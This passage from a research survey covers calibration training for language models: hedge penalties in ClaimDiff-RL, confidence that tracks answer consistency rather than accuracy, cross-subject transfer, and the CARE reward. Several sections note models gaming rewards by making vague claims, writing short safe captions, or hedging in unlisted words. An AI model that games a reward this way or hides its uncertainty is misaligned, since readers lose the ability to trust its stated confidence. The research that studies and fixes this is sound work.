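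A model can also look calibrated by making vague claims, without using any hedging words. A reward that counts only the share of claims that are true, and not how informative they are, directly encourages this. Some of Band and colleagues' gains on biographies came from less precise claims. In an image caption, the claim that a sign shows "several Chinese characters" is nearly always safe and doesn't require the model to read them.

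### A penalty on cautious wording

That caption is an example from *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which tries to stop a model from hedging its way out of errors. The model, based on Qwen3-VL-32B, writes long image captions. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, lists the differences between each caption and a reference caption, checks them against the image, and records the errors on both sides. In one version of the reward,

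$$R = \frac12 - \frac12\cdot\frac{E_A - E_B}{1.6\,D}$$

where D is the number of differences, and E_A and E_B are the errors in the model's caption and in the reference. A false claim counts 1.6, an omission 1.25 and a flaw of style 1.

The team listed differences one by one because, when the judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10, the model learned to write short, safe captions that made fewer false claims but left out more facts. When the judge had no reference caption for comparison, the model's average score on a separate captioning test fell from 69.5 to 65.8, while the reward described above raised it to 71.5.

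Two rules deal with hedges. The judge treats "possibly red" or "red or orange" as an error if the image clearly shows the color, but accepts it if the image is unclear. A program then counts cautious phrases and multiplies the reward by

$$\exp\big(-0.1\cdot\max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\big)$$

Here n_amb is the number of such phrases and n_free is a quota of one for every 90 words. The list includes "probably", "appears", "about", "some kind of", "hard to tell" and pairs such as "X or Y". The program matches these phrases without using the image. A 270-word caption with eight of them is five over its quota and keeps 61% of its reward.

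| Relative reward | Cautious phrases per 100 words | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 1.75 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| With the penalty | 0.89 | 1.52 | 0.80 |

The penalty halved the hedging, and false claims didn't increase. But it probably also suppresses warranted hedges. For a caption as good as its reference (R = 0.5) with ten differences, one more false claim lowers the reward by 0.05, and one more omission lowers it by 0.039. Once the caption has used up its quota of hedges, one more lowers the reward by 0.048, even if the image is unclear and the judge accepts the hedge. Hedging then lowers the reward more than omitting the detail, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the detail flatly if it has more than a 22% chance of being right, and omitting it otherwise.

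The published figures can't show whether this happened, because they don't separate hedges on clear details from hedges on unclear ones. The test also counts a claim as false only if the image contradicts it, so an unhedged guess about something the image neither confirms nor contradicts isn't counted as an error.

The judge's own rule has a related flaw. It judges a hedge by whether the image settles the question, when a hedge should depend on how reliably the model can read the image. If the model reads small print correctly 60% of the time, it should say "possibly" even when a better reader would be sure of the answer. A proper scoring rule would penalize needless hedges and reward warranted ones without counting phrases. *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges that a model can avoid the penalty more simply by hedging in words that aren't on the list.

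### What trained confidence is based on

Even if the labels are right, the scoring rule is proper, and the model learns to vary its confidence, that confidence can still track something other than the truth. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied this in ten open models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medicine (MedMCQA), along with arithmetic problems they generated themselves, for a total of five datasets including versions with four and ten options.

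Each model predicted its accuracy on a question before answering. Accuracy meant the probability the model gave to the correct option, which the researchers could read off exactly. They trained a small set of added weights and a probe on the model's final activations to minimize the squared error of the prediction. This was supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, and the conditions were close to ideal because the researchers used a proper score and no checker that could make mistakes.

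They compared the trained confidence with accuracy and also with consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's choices are:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

A model can be consistent without being accurate. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia assigns 97% probability to Sydney and 1% each to Canberra, Melbourne and Perth. Its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. On another question, it assigns 97% to the right option and 1% to each of the others, so its accuracy is 0.97 but its consistency is still 0.88. If the model's confidence followed its consistency, it would be equally confident in both answers, and a reader would trust Sydney as much as the right answer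 to the other question.

Yax and colleagues split each dataset by topic, so the models never trained on the test topics. For MedMCQA, these were ophthalmology, physiology and skin. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's confidence had a correlation of 0.73, although some of that gain may come from using a probe instead of asking the models for a number.

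On academic subjects and medicine, however, confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen 3.5 9B on medicine, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model gave high confidence to many questions on which it consistently picked a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate of blind guessing, although its real accuracy was lower on many questions. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

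The arithmetic test was closer to the training questions, which included one-digit addition and two-digit multiplication but not multiplication by a one-digit number. To separate the effect of the subject from the effect of this closeness, Yax and colleagues tested every model on all five datasets. The last column of the table gives confidence's correlation with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so a negative number means that confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy.

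| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects and medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 |

Arithmetic is not a special case, since the confidence of models trained on other subjects also followed consistency there. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was in meaning from the training questions, the closer confidence came to consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

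The order of learning supports the same conclusion. Confidence began to track consistency early in training and accuracy later. On academic subjects and medicine, it tracked accuracy only for the training questions themselves. Yax and colleagues compare the way accuracy was learned to an outside observer remembering which kinds of question the model gets right. That knowledge doesn't extend to subjects the observer hasn't seen, whereas consistency is available for any question. The researchers also moved the probe to the middle of the network, in case it had just been reading the answer probabilities near the output. Confidence still tracked consistency, but its close tracking of arithmetic accuracy largely disappeared.

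Unlike a stock phrase, these hedges vary with the model's actual state, so they are roughly faithful, and consistent answers are right often enough to make the hedges useful. But they fail on firmly held errors, where a reader most needs a warning. Yax and colleagues suspect that such errors may be undetectable from the inside, because a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. The study covered only small, compressed models answering without reasoning. The suspicion may be too pessimistic for larger models that reason before stating a confidence, since they can sometimes catch a mistake by checking it.

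### Evidence that calibration does carry over

Several studies find that training a model's confidence on one subject also improves its calibration on others. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics and improved their calibration on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and on TriviaQA, though other methods were sometimes slightly better at predicting which answers would be wrong. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a separate companion that learned to estimate confidence on mathematics stayed well calibrated on factual questions, where its lead over other methods was larger than on mathematics. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trained models on mathematics or code and tested them on the other, and its method kept its lead in calibration. A reward combining correctness with the Brier score matched that method on code when the models were trained on code, but not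 when they were trained on mathematics.

The choice of training data also matters. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that reinforcement learning consistently improved confidence on unfamiliar tasks with little change in accuracy. Training on HotpotQA helped with medical case reports, but not the other way around. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), which studies models that carry out multi-step tasks, found that transfer worked best between similar tasks. But a calibrator trained on seven datasets together gave the best calibration on GAIA, which was not among them.

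*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a negative result. Training on confidence signals in a model's activations produced improvements that carried over between datasets that call for similar reasoning, but not consistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

The positive results conflict less with those of Yax and colleagues than they seem to. A model that learns to report how consistent its answers are will improve its average calibration and AUROC on almost any subject where its consistent answers are mostly right. Better averages on a new subject are therefore good evidence that the model isn't just using stock phrases or giving every claim the same confidence, but weak evidence that it can spot errors it makes consistently.

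### Tests that tell substance from look

One useful test measures resolution within each topic. If Model B gives 90% to every claim about capitals and 30% to every claim about birthdays, it has good resolution overall but none within either topic, so its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which birthdays to look up. Many studies report a separate AUROC for each dataset, which is a coarse version of this test because a dataset like TriviaQA covers hundreds of topics.

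To check a model's confidence in firmly held errors, a tester can ask it each question many times, keep the questions it nearly always answers the same way, and compare its confidence in the right answers with its confidence in the wrong ones. The two groups are about equally consistent, so any difference in confidence must come from something else. Yax and colleagues' plots of confidence against accuracy are close to this test, and their models did badly at the low end.

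Removing a source tests whether a model's confidence depends on evidence. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly with the relevant web page in the prompt, and 40% without it. Its average confidence should fall from about 90% to about 40% when the page is removed. The tester should also try an irrelevant page of the same length, because the model may have learned only to be confident whenever the prompt contains a document. Damani and colleagues' version of HotpotQA, in which many questions lack necessary paragraphs, would suit this test, though the tester would need each question both with and without its source.

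The most direct test is to count how many answers a user could accept by relying on the model's hedges. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, count how many can be accepted, starting from the most confident, with at most 5% of them wrong. Models that round their confidence do badly on this test because users can't rank answers that share the same number. Suppose a model gives 95% to its top 60 answers and four of them are wrong. The user has to accept all 60 or none, and the error rate of 6.7% is too high, so they can't accept any. If the model had given 96% to 40 of those answers, with one error among them, the user could accept those 40.

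The CARE method pools recent answers to many questions and finds the confidence threshold τ that would let a user accept the most answers within a given error rate. A right answer with confidence c earns (c − τ)² if c is above τ and loses that amount if c is below it. The gain and loss are swapped for a wrong answer. With τ at 0.5, a right answer stated at 70% confidence earns 0.04. CARE does this for several error rates, each with its own τ.

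This part of the reward isn't proper when the thresholds are held fixed, because any answer more likely right than wrong would earn the most at 100% confidence. Rodriguez and Rohrbach add rewards for spreading confidence over the scale and for avoiding repeated values. Random variation would earn these rewards too, so only the results can show whether the variation reflects how likely the answers are to be right. The table gives results for models trained on mathematics. The average error is taken over all levels of acceptance, from accepting only the most confident answers to accepting all of them, and lower is better.

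| Method | Mathematics: accepted at 5% error | Average error | Other subjects: accepted at 5% error | Average error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness + Brier score | 0.8% | 19.3% | 4.9% | 38.7% | 56.6% |
| Weighted thresholds (Wu and colleagues) | 0.0% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 37.6% | 55.7% |
| Separate classifier | 33.6% | 12.8% | 1.5% | 45.2% | 52.5% |
| CARE | 42.4% | 12.5% | 15.9% | 37.7% | 53.6% |

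On mathematics the variety was real, because the average error also fell. The jump from 0.8% to 42.4% still overstates the difference, since a few errors among tied answers can bring the first figure close to zero. On other subjects, CARE did best at the strict 5% limit but was no better than the weighted thresholds on average, and its accuracy was lower. After training on HotpotQA instead, CARE had 23.6% of its answers accepted on other subjects, compared with 12.3% for correctness plus the Brier score.

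Rodriguez and Rohrbach work out each cutoff from the test's correct answers, but a real reader has only the stated confidence and the stakes. To test that case, an experimenter could set the cutoff in advance to suit the stakes, then add up the reader's gains and losses. This total should be compared with the total when every claim is given the same confidence. If the varied hedges don't give a better result, they haven't helped the reader decide. The closest experiment with human readers is Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' trivia game, which had only five players.
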